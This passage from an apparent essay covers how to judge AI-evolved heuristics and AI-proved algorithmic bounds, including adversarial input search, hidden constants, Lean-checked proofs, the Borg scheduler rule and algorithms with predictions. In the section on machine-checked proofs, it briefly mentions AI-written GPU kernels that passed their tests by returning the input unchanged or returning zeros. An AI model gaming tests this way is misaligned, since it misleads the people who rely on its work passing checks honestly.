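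On 1,500 held-out samples from a 20-node network, Robusta's largest gap to the optimum was 0.5% of the gap for pinning, compared with 14% for ordinary FunSearch. Robusta's average gap was also smaller, and the running times were similar.

These numbers are probably too favorable to Robusta. It generated adversarial inputs only for the original pinning rule and reused them throughout the search, so the new heuristics may have weaknesses that these inputs do not trigger. When the researchers tested a heuristic developed on a smaller network on one with 196 nodes, the worst gap was 27%, compared with 46% for pinning. That is a useful improvement, but much smaller than the first result suggests. All the experiments concern a single routing problem.

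RAISE avoids reusing old inputs by searching every few generations for new ones on which the current best rule does badly. *MOSAIC* (Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri, 2026) goes further by developing instances and heuristics together. For each pair of heuristics, the system evolves some instances to maximise the ratio of the first heuristic's cost to the second's, then others to minimise it. It uses a decision tree to identify which features of an instance predict the better heuristic, and keeps a specialist for each region of the feature space. If the search finds no instance on which one heuristic wins, however, the system treats the other as better everywhere and gives it the loser's regions without further tests. That conclusion could easily be wrong, because the search runs for at most ten generations of 50 instances.

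### Bad inputs for human-designed heuristics

The same kind of search has found weaknesses in algorithms people designed decades ago. Nikoleit and colleagues looked for lists of items that Best-Fit packs badly when the items arrive in random order, using FunSearch to evolve programs that each print a list. The evaluator shuffled each list 10,000 times and divided Best-Fit's average number of bins by the optimal number. At the time, the best known lower bound on Best-Fit's absolute random-order ratio was 1.3.

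With a small language model, FunSearch found a list that scored 1.497. The bins had size 1, and the list had seven items of size 0.114, five of 0.08, one of 0.2 and one of 0.6. The researchers noticed the repetition, removed the two items that appeared only once and got a pattern with one adjustable number $m$. In this pattern, bins hold $m(m+1)$ units, and the list has $m$ items of size $m+1$ and $m+1$ items of size $m$.

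For $m = 6$, there are six items of size 7 and seven of size 6, and bins hold 42. Two bins are enough, one for each size. No other packing uses only two bins, because the items add up to 84, so both bins must be full, and no mixture of 6s and 7s adds up to 42. Best-Fit always puts the first six items into the same bin, so it needs a third bin unless those six are all the same size, which happens in about one shuffle in 200. As $m$ grows, the chance of that tends to zero and the ratio tends to 3/2, which proves the new lower bound of 1.5.

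An ordinary local search, which adjusted the item sizes directly, reached 1.478. Its list had 13 different sizes and no visible pattern, so the researchers had nothing to generalise. Programs that print lists are more likely to contain repetition and loops, which people can simplify.

The new instance always compares three bins with two, so it has no bearing on the lower bound of 1.144 for long lists.

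Nikoleit and colleagues got a stronger result for the knapsack problem, which is to choose valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. The Nemhauser–Ullmann algorithm adds items one at a time and keeps a list of the best trade-offs between weight and value. In all previously known examples, no intermediate list was more than a small factor longer than the final one. FunSearch found an instance where an intermediate list was 647 times as long as the final one. The researchers turned it into a family of instances which proves that the algorithm's running time can't be bounded by a polynomial in the size of its input and output. For a related question about k-means clustering, the method produced no general result.

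### Interpreting a successful or failed search

One valid input on which the new program loses refutes the claim that it never loses. Nikoleit and colleagues disproved a conjecture from earlier work that the value of a rounding algorithm's solution to a fuel-distribution puzzle is never more than twice the optimum. They found an instance where it is 4.65 times the optimum. A claim about average performance can still hold after such a discovery, because one instance may have almost no weight in the average.

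A failed search proves nothing about the inputs it did not try, and even good tools miss the worst cases. MetaEase matched or exceeded the best earlier gap in 60% of its experiments but fell short in the rest, by about 35% in some. The largest known loss is therefore a lower bound on the true worst case. If a solver rules out a larger loss on every other input in a limited set, however, that amounts to a proof for the set. MetaOpt did this for first-fit decreasing on lists that fit into six bins.

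Finding a bad input does not show how often it will occur in use. The replication program's crash requires fewer than 20 experts, so an operator whose models all have at least 20 will never see it. If a tool such as XPlain has described a region of bad inputs, the operator can count how many past workloads fall inside it. If none of 30,000 independent workloads do, the $3/n$ rule puts the rate below one in 10,000, as long as future workloads come from the same distribution. This reasoning fails if outsiders can choose the inputs, because an attacker who knows of a workload that makes a scheduler run out of memory can submit it repeatedly.

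## When a proof is offered: what a worst-case result establishes

An adversarial search that finds no bad input can still have missed one. A proof can cover all inputs at once, sometimes with a short argument. For example, First-Fit and Best-Fit never use more than twice the optimal number of bins. Both rules open a new bin only when the item fits in no open one. Suppose a packing ended with two bins that were each at most half full. The first item in the later bin took up at most half a bin, so it would have fit in the earlier one, and the rule would not have opened a new bin. At most one bin can therefore be half full or less. If the rule uses $k$ bins, the other $k-1$ are more than half full, so any packing needs more than $(k-1)/2$ bins. Since the number of bins is a whole number, $k$ is at most twice the optimum.

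This argument covers even lists nobody has thought of, because it relies on one property of the rule and assumes nothing about the list. It does not apply to c12, which often opens a new bin while an old one still has room.

In autumn 2026, AI systems proved worst-case results about some of the most studied problems in computing. To judge what such a theorem means for a user, a reader needs to know the computing model, whether the output is exact, how large the hidden constants are, and at what input size the gain begins.

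### Multiplication, Fourier transforms and spanning trees

Long multiplication of two $n$-digit numbers takes about $n^2$ single-digit products. For 1234 × 5678, an example from *What AI math is like* (Vitalik, 2026), these products add up column by column to 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32, and carrying then gives 7,006,652. Faster methods get the same column sums using the Fourier transform, which converts $n$ samples of a signal into the strengths of $n$ frequencies. They transform both lists of digits, multiply the results entry by entry and transform back.

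Harvey and van der Hoeven, in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, used Fourier transforms to multiply two $n$-bit numbers in $O(n \log n)$ operations on bits. Most experts believed that this was the best possible, according to Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*. But in October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm with the bound

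$$O\left(n (\log n)^{1-\varepsilon}\right), \qquad \varepsilon \approx 1.63 \times 10^{-55}.$$

Within days, Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records, listed improved versions with $\varepsilon \approx 0.0015$ on 11 October and $\varepsilon \approx 0.0016$ the next day.

The fast Fourier transform, which Cooley and Tukey published in 1965, takes about $n \log n$ operations and is used in MRI scanners, audio software and mobile phones. OpenAI's first improvement, also in October, lowered the exponent of the logarithm by only $10^{-13}$. On 24 November the company proved that the minimum number of operations in the standard theoretical model is about $n\sqrt{\log n}$, up to arbitrarily small extra powers of the logarithm. The result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Maier (2026) reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that an outsider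 has rebuilt and rechecked the proof.

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point of a network. Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026), in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, introduced an algorithm that finds one in time proportional to $m$, the number of links to choose from. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, relates that they credit an AI model, OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, with the main ideas. The best earlier deterministic method, which Chazelle published in 2000, takes time proportional to $m\,\alpha(m,n)$ on a network of $n$ points, where $\alpha$ is the very slowly growing inverse Ackermann function. Karger, Klein and Tarjan had already reached linear time in 1995, but their algorithm makes random choices and its time bound holds only in expectation, while the new algorithm's bound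 holds on every run.

The theorem also changes what is known about an older algorithm, which Pettie and Ramachandran published in 2002. According to lecture notes from the University of Illinois, they proved it optimal but could not work out its running time. That time is within a constant factor of the smallest number of comparisons between link costs that any deterministic method needs. The theorem shows that a linear number of comparisons is enough, so the 2002 algorithm must also run in linear time. No benchmark could have detected this improvement in its guarantee in November 2026, because the algorithm itself did not change.

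### The computing model and the kind of output

Each of these bounds counts steps on an idealised machine, and the machines differ.

| Result | Model | What counts as a step |
|---|---|---|
| Integer multiplication | Multitape Turing machine, or Boolean circuit | An operation on a few bits or symbols |
| Fourier transform, $n\sqrt{\log n}$ | Linear circuit | A weighted sum of two values already available |
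| Minimum spanning tree | Comparison model | A comparison of two link costs, or an ordinary bookkeeping step |

The multiplication result uses a demanding model, a machine that works on single bits, so the count includes all the work of operating on large numbers. The linear circuit model is less demanding because it handles each value exactly, however many digits that takes, and leaves out the work of designing the circuit for a given $n$ and fetching values from memory. The theorem also shows that no linear circuit can do substantially better than $n\sqrt{\log n}$, but it doesn't cover programs that combine their inputs in other ways.

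Yao and Liu (2026), in *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound*, prove a much smaller saving in a model closer to an ordinary computer. Their bound is $O(n(\log n)^{1-\delta})$ with $\delta = 0.0030201659$, on a random-access machine, which can read any memory cell in one step. One algorithm handles every length $n$. But the machine still does exact arithmetic on complex numbers, and it is given the complex root of 1 that the transform depends on instead of having to compute it. Real software rounds these numbers, so anyone who implements either Fourier algorithm needs a separate analysis of how the rounding errors build up.

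Other theorems guarantee only an approximate answer. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, lists several such problems from OpenAI's October release. One paper is about approximating, in almost linear time, the edit distance between two texts, which is the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one into the other. Such a program can't replace an exact one when the user needs the exact number. Another paper gives a factor-two approximation for the shortest string that contains every string on a given list. For any list, the result is at most twice as long as necessary, but the theorem doesn't establish whether it is usually 1% or 90% longer. A user with typical data may care more about that difference than about the guarantee.

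### Hidden constants and the size at which the gain begins

The notation $O(n \log n)$ leaves out a constant factor. Suppose an old multiplication method takes $A\,n\log n$ steps and a new one takes $B\,n(\log n)^{1-\varepsilon}$. The new method is faster when $(\log n)^{\varepsilon}$ exceeds $B/A$, or

$$\log n > \left(\frac{B}{A}\right)^{1/\varepsilon}.$$

If the constants are equal, the running time halves when $\log n$ reaches $2^{1/\varepsilon}$. For OpenAI's first version, $1/\varepsilon$ is about $6 \times 10^{54}$, so $\log n$ would have to reach about $2^{6 \times 10^{54}}$, and $n$ would be 2 raised to that power.

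With $\varepsilon = 0.0016$, $\log n$ has to reach $2^{625}$, or about $10^{188}$. The observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. For a number with one bit per atom, $\log n$ is about 266 and the saving would be 0.9%. These figures assume that both methods have the same constant. If the new method's constant were just 1% larger, it would save nothing until $\log n$ passed $1.01^{625}$, or about 500, which means numbers with more than $10^{150}$ bits.

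The theorem it superseded has a similar limitation. Harvey and van der Hoeven's paper applies their new method only to numbers of at least $2^{1729^{12}}$ bits and uses any older method for smaller ones. Numbers that large are too big for any benchmark, so a program that followed this recipe would always run the older method in tests and perform the same.

A larger saving in the exponent matters at smaller input sizes. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether three numbers on a list add up to zero. The classic method takes about $n^2$ steps for a list of $n$ numbers. In October, Williams and Alman lowered this to $n^{1.9992}$ with a crucial idea from an Anthropic model, and less than a week later Big O Speedrun listed a Lean-verified bound of $n^{1.962}$. The table gives the input size at which the running time would halve if the old and new constant factors were equal.

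| Result | Old bound | New bound | Time halves at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, first version | $n\log n$ | $n(\log n)^{1-1.63\times10^{-55}}$ | $\log n \approx 2^{6\times10^{54}}$ |
| Multiplication, 12 October | $n\log n$ | $n(\log n)^{0.9984}$ | $\log n \approx 10^{188}$ |
| Fourier transform, Yao and Liu | $n\log n$ | $n(\log n)^{0.99698}$ | $\log n \approx 10^{100}$ |
| Fourier transform, linear circuits | $n\log n$ | $n\sqrt{\log n}$ | $n = 16$ |
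| 3SUM, first version | $n^2$ | $n^{1.9992}$ | $n \approx 10^{376}$ |
| 3SUM, 11 October | $n^2$ | $n^{1.962}$ | $n \approx 80$ million |

The large entries rule out a practical gain, but the small ones don't establish one. The $n\sqrt{\log n}$ bound gives no reason to expect a faster transform of 16 samples, because it leaves out the constant and small extra powers of the logarithm. Vitalik describes most of the recent AI-discovered algorithms as "galactic", meaning their constants are too large to matter at any practical size.

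For spanning trees, the new algorithm's advantage hardly grows with the size of the network. Bader (2020) notes in *1st Algorithmic Breakthrough in 40 years for solving the Minimum Spanning Tree*, in connection with a related problem, that the inverse Ackermann function is usually around 3 or 4 in practice. Removing this factor from the running time can therefore make the method at most about four times faster. If the new algorithm's constant factor is more than four times Chazelle's, it will be slower on every network used in practice.

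These results are general improvements that may show no gain on any benchmark. c12, by contrast, beats Best-Fit on lists from its own generator but loses badly on some others. A benchmark ranking that put c12 above the new multiplication algorithm for usefulness could well be correct, even though the multiplication algorithm is the greater contribution to knowledge.

*Faster Fourier Transform* (Cook, 2026) calls the October result faster only in a "VERY theoretical sense". Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the results in OpenAI's October release. He expects some uses to come later, once mathematicians understand the ideas in the proofs and apply them elsewhere. That is plausible, but a company choosing a multiplication library this year has no reason to wait for such uses.

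### Exact identities found by search

Some results of automated search come with a guarantee of correctness on every input, even though the search itself only tried things and scored them. These are exact identities. In a small example from Scientific American, the task is to multiply 12 by 34. With $a=1$, $b=2$, $c=3$ and $d=4$, the ordinary method computes $ac$, $ad$, $bc$ and $bd$. Karatsuba's method needs only three multiplications, because

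$$ad + bc = (a+b)(c+d) - ac - bd.$$

Here $(1+2)(3+4) = 21$, and subtracting 3 and 8 leaves 10. The product is therefore 300 + 100 + 8 = 408. Multiplying out the brackets proves the identity for all numbers, so testing it on particular numbers can't add anything.

AlphaEvolve found a larger identity of this kind in 2025. The product of two 4 by 4 matrices (square grids of numbers) has 16 entries, each a sum of four products, so the ordinary method takes 64 multiplications. Strassen's method from 1969, applied twice, takes 49. AlphaEvolve's scheme takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. The system evolved a numerical program that searched for such schemes but was not guaranteed to find one. The scheme it found is easy to check, however. There are 256 possible products of an entry from one matrix with an entry from the other, and each must have the right coefficient in each of the 16 results.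 Checking these 4,096 coefficients proves that the scheme works for every pair of matrices.

A scheme with fewer multiplications may not save time, because it needs more additions. The ordinary method uses 48 additions, while Strassen's, in its original form, uses 198. On a processor that adds no faster than it multiplies, Strassen's 247 total operations take longer than the ordinary method's 112.

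The balance changes if the 16 entries are themselves matrices, or blocks, which both Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's schemes allow. Multiplying two $s$ by $s$ blocks takes $2s^3 - s^2$ operations and adding them takes only $s^2$, so avoiding 15 multiplications but doing 150 more additions reduces the total once blocks are 6 by 6 or larger. This count ignores the time needed to move data. Graphics processors also have circuits built for ordinary matrix multiplication, so the real break-even point can be far higher and depends on the chip.

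Going from 49 to 48 multiplications reduces the count by about 2%, and using the scheme again inside each block compounds the reduction. With six levels, enough for 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, the scheme needs 11.6% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. But a complex multiplication takes at least three real ones, so the original scheme doesn't help with real matrices. Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic soon found a version that needs no complex coefficients.

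Applied recursively, AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication scheme multiplies $n$ by $n$ matrices in about $n^{2.79}$ steps. According to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, OpenAI says it proved in November that the best possible exponent is 9/4, or 2.25, which would also refute a long-standing conjecture that it is 2. An exponent of 9/4 would make AlphaEvolve's scheme far from optimal for very large matrices. The scheme's advantage is that it is fully explicit, so a programmer can count its operations, implement it in an afternoon and time it on the chip that will run it.

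### What a machine-checked proof certifies

Proofs can contain mistakes, and long AI-generated ones are hard for people to read. Fortnow's catalogue marks which of OpenAI's October results have Lean proofs and quotes the company's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Aaronson notes that OpenAI retracted one of the unformalized results, related to a famous geometry problem called the Hodge conjecture, because of a sign error that Lean would have caught.

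A Lean proof can also be about a program's actual code. Gopinathan (2026), in *FizzBuzz at the Frontier*, asked AI agents to write the fastest possible program for FizzBuzz, a counting game that replaces multiples of 3 with "Fizz", multiples of 5 with "Buzz" and multiples of both with "FizzBuzz". The agents wrote 1,053 lines of assembly code (low-level processor instructions). They also proved in Lean that, for every $n$, the program outputs exactly the bytes of the first $n$ lines of the game, on any configuration of up to 64 threads.

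The agents can optimise aggressively because they have to prove that each new version still produces the right output. This requirement would have stopped the GPU kernel that passed its tests by returning the input unchanged, but not the kernels that returned zeros where zero was always correct.

The theorem does not cover speed. Gopinathan measured that over ten runs on one type of processor, and the slowest reached 334 gigabytes per second. The record for a human-written program, 224 gigabytes per second, comes from an older processor, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. (He also reports that the slowest run beat the fastest recorded human run on the same machine.)

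A machine-checked proof can cover running time if its model counts steps. Yao and Liu's Lean theorem proves both that a Fourier transform algorithm computes the right values and how its work grows with $n$. But the theorem counts operations on an idealised machine. To prove a limit on running time in seconds, the agents would need a model of the processor's timing, including the effects of its caches and delays when other programs use the same memory.

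The guarantee on output also depends on a model. Gopinathan's agents wrote their own description of the processor and the Linux operating system, and the theorem holds for a machine that behaves as described. If the description is wrong about even one instruction, the program could print something different on a real machine.

Readers also have to check what the theorem states. Gopinathan gives the example of a theorem that a FizzBuzz function returns "FizzBuzz" for every multiple of 15. A function that returned "FizzBuzz" for every number would satisfy it. To avoid this problem, Yao and Liu checked their theorem against a reference statement of the problem. For a packing program, the easiest theorem to prove is that it places every item and never overfills a bin. c12 could do both on every possible list, but a limit on the number of bins it uses would need a separate theorem. The lists on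 which c12 uses twice as many bins as Best-Fit restrict how strong that theorem could be.

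## When a gain on one distribution is what the user needs

A warehouse that packs long lists of items of sizes 20 to 100 into bins of capacity 150 would use 2% to 3% fewer bins if it replaced Best-Fit with c12. c12 wastes space on items of size 10, but this doesn't affect the warehouse if such items never arrive. Many users likewise solve the same kind of instance every day.

In caching, a gain on one workload can be what the user needs. *Vulcan* compared 17 eviction rules on 106 recorded storage workloads, and no rule was the best on even half of them. The rule ARC did better with tiny caches and LIRS with large ones. Rules evolved for particular workloads cut the cache miss rate by up to half. But specialisation isn't always necessary. When the same researchers evolved a rule for running jobs on spot machines (cheap cloud machines that the provider can withdraw), a single general rule beat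 all the baselines.

### Google's data-centre scheduler

Google's cluster manager, Borg, assigns incoming jobs to machines. A machine with no free memory can't accept another job even if its processors are idle, so that processor capacity is "stranded". Google DeepMind treated the task as online bin packing in which each item has two sizes, CPU and memory. If a job would take a fraction $u$ of a machine's free CPU and $v$ of its free memory, AlphaEvolve's rule gives the machine the score

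$$-\left(u + v + \frac{v}{u} + \frac{u}{v}\right).$$

Borg prefers machines with higher scores, though it also has other objectives. For example, these are the scores of three machines for a job that needs 4 CPUs and 8 GB:

| Machine | Free CPUs | Free memory | $u$ | $v$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 40 GB | 0.8 | 0.2 | −5.25 |
| B | 8 | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3 |
| C | 16 | 32 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 |

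Machine A would have 32 GB left but only one CPU, so most of that memory could go unused. The last two terms of the formula penalise this imbalance. The first two favour emptier machines, unlike Best-Fit, which favours fuller ones.

AlphaEvolve started from the rule then in production and scored candidates in a simulator, using historical snapshots of jobs and capacity across Google's data centres. Google DeepMind then tested the best candidate on more recent workloads that the search had not used, and deployed it in all the data centres. Measurements after the rollout confirmed the simulated gain, which averaged 0.7% of all computing resources. By May 2025, the rule had been in use for over a year, according to Google DeepMind's announcement.

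The white paper gives the new rule but not the old one, the size of the test set, the details of the simulator or how much the gain varies. *A Taxonomy of Schedulers* (2025) cites a 2015 description of Borg's scoring as a hybrid that tries to reduce gaps in resource use, but Google may have changed the scoring before AlphaEvolve's search. An outsider therefore can't repeat the comparison or tell how good the baseline was.

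The evidence is still strong for Google, which measured the gain on the machines and jobs it cares about. The risk was also limited because Borg applies the rule only to machines that can run the job, so a bad score can waste capacity but can't put a job where it doesn't fit. Another company, with a different mix of jobs and machines, would need its own test.

### Choosing an algorithm from samples

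Data-driven algorithm design is the theory of choosing an algorithm for one source of instances. Gupta and Roughgarden (2015), in *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection*, start with a family of algorithms and an unknown distribution of instances. The user draws $m$ independent instances, runs the algorithms on them and picks the one with the best average. If costs lie between 0 and $H$, this choice is within $2\varepsilon$ of the best algorithm in the family, with probability at least $1-\delta$, as long as

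$$m \ge C\left(\frac{H}{\varepsilon}\right)^2\left(d + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

where $C$ is a constant and $d$, the pseudo-dimension, measures how varied the family is. For a finite family, $d$ is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of algorithms.

Even an infinite family can have a small $d$. For example, a greedy rule for the knapsack problem might rank items by $\text{value}/\text{size}^\rho$, then pack them in that order. Setting $\rho = 0$ ranks by value, and $\rho = 1$ ranks by value per unit of size. Two items of different sizes swap places at only one setting of $\rho$. A list of 100 items has 4,950 pairs, so the rule can behave in only about 10,000 different ways on it, and $d$ is below 20. A search over free-form programs has no such limit, which is why the bounds for evolved programs were much weaker.

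For its 2016 auction of television spectrum, the US Federal Communications Commission needed a greedy rule that favoured valuable stations and penalised those that interfered with many others. It chose a formula by trial and error on synthetic instances that it considered representative. Gupta and Roughgarden suggest that their theory justifies this approach in hindsight, for sufficiently simple families of rules. But the theory can't show that the synthetic instances resembled the real auction.

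The guarantee assumes that the sample and all future instances are drawn independently from the same distribution. In *How much data is sufficient to learn high-performing algorithms?*, Balcan, Kingsford and colleagues (2019) extend the theory to many more families under this assumption. Balcan warns in the survey *Data-driven Algorithm Design* (2020) that complex families can overfit even when the assumption holds.

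The assumption fails if the workload changes over time. It also fails if the sample consists of a thousand near-copies of one day's work, because the effective sample size is then much smaller than $m$. Deployment can also change the inputs, for example if customers learn which jobs a new scheduler starts first and describe their own jobs accordingly.

Some researchers drop the assumption and let the user choose an algorithm again before each instance. They measure regret, which is how much worse the user's choices perform than the best single algorithm in hindsight. Gupta and Roughgarden proved that for some natural families, no method can make the average regret vanish on every sequence of instances. A method can achieve this if the instances contain some randomness, as in smoothed analysis. *Algorithm Configuration for Structured Pfaffian Settings* (2024) lists later results of this type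 for knapsack, pricing and clustering.

### When a better average is not enough

A user with a stable distribution may still care about more than the mean. In *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026) had a language model write rules for admitting requests to a GPU batch of limited capacity. They ran the searches on two days of request records from Microsoft's Azure cloud and tested the rules on five later days, with first come, first served as the baseline.

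| What the search optimised | Average gain over baseline | Streams where it lost | Average result on worst 5% of streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference from the baseline | 29.8% | 7.5% | 9.2% loss |
| Mean of the worst 5% of differences | 12.3% | Under 0.01% | 6.0% gain |

The rules with the higher average rejected low-value requests to save room for valuable ones. They lost mostly on short streams, which ended before enough valuable requests arrived. c12 loses on short lists for a similar reason. An operator who cares only about total throughput should prefer the first row, but one who has promised each customer a minimum level of service might prefer the second.

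If a program beats the baseline on average over the 5% of workloads where it compares worst, it also beats the baseline on average over all workloads, because the mean of the worst differences can't be better than the mean of all of them. Karimi and colleagues tested 35 final programs on about 28,000 fresh workloads each, and 24 met this worst-5% standard with 99% confidence. The result applies only to the distribution that supplied the workloads, so a change in distribution requires a new test. No program can meet the standard if the baseline is already optimal on 5% of workloads, because it leaves no room for improvement there.

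### Keeping the old program as a safety net

On an offline problem, a user can run both programs and keep the better solution, which is never worse than the baseline's. This takes the sum of the two running times. Suppose the new program uses 10 fewer bins than the baseline on each of nine lists and 30 more on the tenth. Using the new program every time saves 60 bins, while keeping the better packing for each list saves 90.

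Running two weak rules and keeping the better solution can give a guarantee that neither rule has alone. Ranking knapsack items by value per unit of size can fail badly, because a tiny item can keep out a huge, valuable one. Ranking by value can fail too, because one large item can keep out a hundred small ones that are worth far more in total. But if every item fits on its own, the better of the two solutions is always worth at least half the optimum. When items are ranked by value per unit, the first item that doesn't fit and the items already packed are together worth at least the optimum, because they have the best value per unit and more than fill the knapsack. So either the packed items or the item that didn't fit must be worth at least half the optimum. Ranking by value always does at least as well as that single item, because it packs the most valuable item first.

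The new program also needs limits on time and memory, since most of the weaknesses AIChilles found in evolved systems code involved one or the other. If the program exceeds a limit, the user takes the baseline's solution.

If both programs give correct answers and only speed matters, the computer can alternate between them, one step each, and stop when either finishes. If they would take $t'$ and $t$ steps alone, the total is at most about

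$$2\min(t', t).$$

Alternating steps of the simplex and ellipsoid methods, for instance, would guarantee polynomial time in the worst case and usually take no more than about twice as long as the simplex method alone. The steps can also be split unevenly. If a new program that takes 10 seconds alone gets 90% of the steps, it finishes in about 11 seconds. If it never finishes, a baseline that takes 100 seconds alone needs 1,000 seconds, compared with 200 seconds under an equal split.

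Neither method works directly for online packing, because the items are already in the first rule's bins by the time it becomes clear which rule was better.

### Algorithms with predictions

An online rule that specialises effectively relies on a prediction about its inputs. Researchers who study algorithms with predictions make that prediction explicit and limit how much worse the rule performs if it is wrong. A rule's consistency is its competitive ratio when the prediction is correct, and its robustness is its worst competitive ratio over all predictions.

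Ski rental is the standard example. Renting skis costs 1 a day and buying them costs $b$, but the skier doesn't know how long the season will last. Without a forecast, the best deterministic rule is to rent for $b-1$ days and then buy, which never costs more than twice the optimum. A skier who fully trusts a forecast buys at once if it predicts at least $b$ days and otherwise always rents. This is optimal if the forecast is right. But if skis cost 100 and a season forecast to be short lasts 10,000 days, the skier pays 100 times the optimum.

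*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024) uses a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 to set how far to trust the forecast. If the forecast is for a long season, the skier buys at the start of day $\lambda b$, and otherwise at the start of day $b/\lambda$ (both rounded up).

Suppose $b = 100$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. After a forecast of a long season, the skier rents for 49 days and buys on day 50, for a total cost of 149. If the season is long, the optimum is 100 and the ratio is 1.49. If it ends on day 50, the optimum is 50 and the ratio is 2.98. After a forecast of a short season, the skier buys on day 200, so the worst total is 299 against an optimum of 100. In general, consistency is $1+\lambda$ and robustness is $1+1/\lambda$.

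| $\lambda$ | Ratio if the forecast is right | Ratio at worst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the rule without a forecast) | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |

The best $\lambda$ depends on how reliable the forecast is. If the forecast is right 90% of the time, the average of the two limits is $0.9(1+\lambda) + 0.1(1+1/\lambda)$, which has a minimum of 1.6 at $\lambda = 1/3$. If the forecast is right only half the time, the minimum is 2, at $\lambda = 1$, so the skier might as well ignore it. *Learning Predictions for Algorithms with Predictions* (2022) shows that a user who faces many seasons can also learn a good $\lambda$ over time.

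### Bin packing with a forecast of item sizes

*Online Bin Packing with Predictions* (Angelopoulos, Kamali and Shadkami, 2021) applies the same idea to packing. Item sizes are whole numbers up to the bin capacity $k$, and the forecast gives the share of items of each size. The ProfilePacking algorithm makes a short list of items in the predicted proportions, packs it as well as possible and uses that packing as a template. Each arriving item takes a place reserved for its size, and if none is free, the algorithm starts another copy of the template.

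ProfilePacking is nearly optimal on long lists when its forecast is correct, but it can do terribly when the forecast is wrong. Any rule that is nearly optimal under a correct forecast has the same weakness. Suppose bins hold 100 and the forecast is half 1s and half 99s. If the 1s come first, such a rule has to put nearly every 1 in its own bin to leave room for a 99. If only 1s arrive, almost all of that space stays empty, and the rule can use about 50 times as many bins as necessary.

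Their compromise, Hybrid, packs a share $\lambda$ of the items of each size by template and the rest by First-Fit, in separate bins. (Here a larger $\lambda$ means more trust, the reverse of ski rental.) Let $\eta$ be the forecast error, the sum over all sizes of the difference between the predicted and actual shares. Leaving out small terms, the ratio is at most

$$\lambda(1 + 2\eta k) + 1.7(1-\lambda).$$

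With $k = 100$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the limit is 1.35 for a perfect forecast and 2.35 for an error of 0.01. The template's proven limit is lower than First-Fit's only when the error is below about 0.0035.

In experiments, the template was useful at errors far above the proven threshold. On a million items with Weibull sizes, Hybrid beat both First-Fit and Best-Fit for errors up to about 0.27, with $\lambda$ at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. A forecast from the first 338 items was good enough when $\lambda$ was 0.25 or 0.5. The proven threshold is therefore much too cautious for ordinary random lists, although an operator who needs a guarantee can't go beyond it.

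### What to monitor after deployment

The explanation of why a program wins also indicates which statistics to monitor.

| Program | Statistic | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| c12 | Share of items below 20 | It rises, so gaps that c12 avoids become usable |
| c12 | Items per list | Many lists have fewer than about 90 items |
| c12 | Spread of item sizes | It narrows, so tight fits may become rare |
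| AlphaEvolve's Borg rule | CPU needed per unit of memory | The mix moves away from the historical snapshots |
| Azure admission rules | Requests per stream | Short streams become more common |

A few targeted statistics are better for detecting a change in the distribution than one measure of the whole distribution. In the experiments of Angelopoulos and colleagues, the first 1,000 Weibull items gave a forecast error of 0.19 even though the distribution never changed, so an alarm set at 0.1 would have been a false alarm. But the share of Weibull items below 20 is normally about 8%, and its standard error in a sample of that size is less than one percentage point.

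Input statistics can miss a change that nobody anticipated, so the operator should also keep simulating the baseline on real inputs and compare its performance with the deployed algorithm's. Frequent checks need a strict threshold, since a daily test with a 1% false-alarm rate produces three or four false alarms a year.

For online packing, a simple policy is to return to Best-Fit once the new rule is $K$ bins behind a simulated Best-Fit. On lists with sizes from 65 to 71, c12 falls 20 bins behind after about 40 items, so with $K = 20$ the loss stops growing at about 20 bins. $K$ shouldn't be too small, because c12 often starts slightly behind even on lists where it later uses fewer bins. Many evolved rules have no worst-case guarantee, but this policy has a weak one if Best-Fit starts with new bins after the switch. The total on any list is then at most about 3.4 times the optimum, plus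 a constant, because Best-Fit's ratio of 1.7 applies separately to the items before and after the switch, and neither part needs more bins than the whole list.

Updating the forecast is an alternative to switching back. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested a version of ProfilePacking that regularly recalculates the shares from the most recent items. When the distribution changed every 50,000 items, this version beat First-Fit and Best-Fit on Weibull lists if it used between 2,100 and 25,000 recent items. Smaller samples were too noisy, and larger ones were out of date. On another benchmark it had no advantage because the classic rules were already close to optimal. Borg also has a scheduling method that keeps revising its forecasts of how long virtual machines will run. In an example from Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles*, a new machine is expected to run for 0.2 days, but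 once it has run for a day, it is expected to run for another four.

### Inputs chosen by an opponent

These averages are no guarantee for a user whose inputs come from an opponent, because the opponent can send a rare bad list again and again. An opponent who knows the ski-rental rule can end every season on the day the skier buys, so the skier's usual result becomes the worst case given by the robustness figure.

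Random choices help if the opponent can't see them. When Kumar and colleagues' skier draws the buying day from a suitable distribution, the expected ratios for $\lambda = 0.5$ and expensive skis fall from 1.5 and 3 to about 1.27 and 2.54. These ratios hold against an opponent who knows the method but must fix the length of the season in advance.

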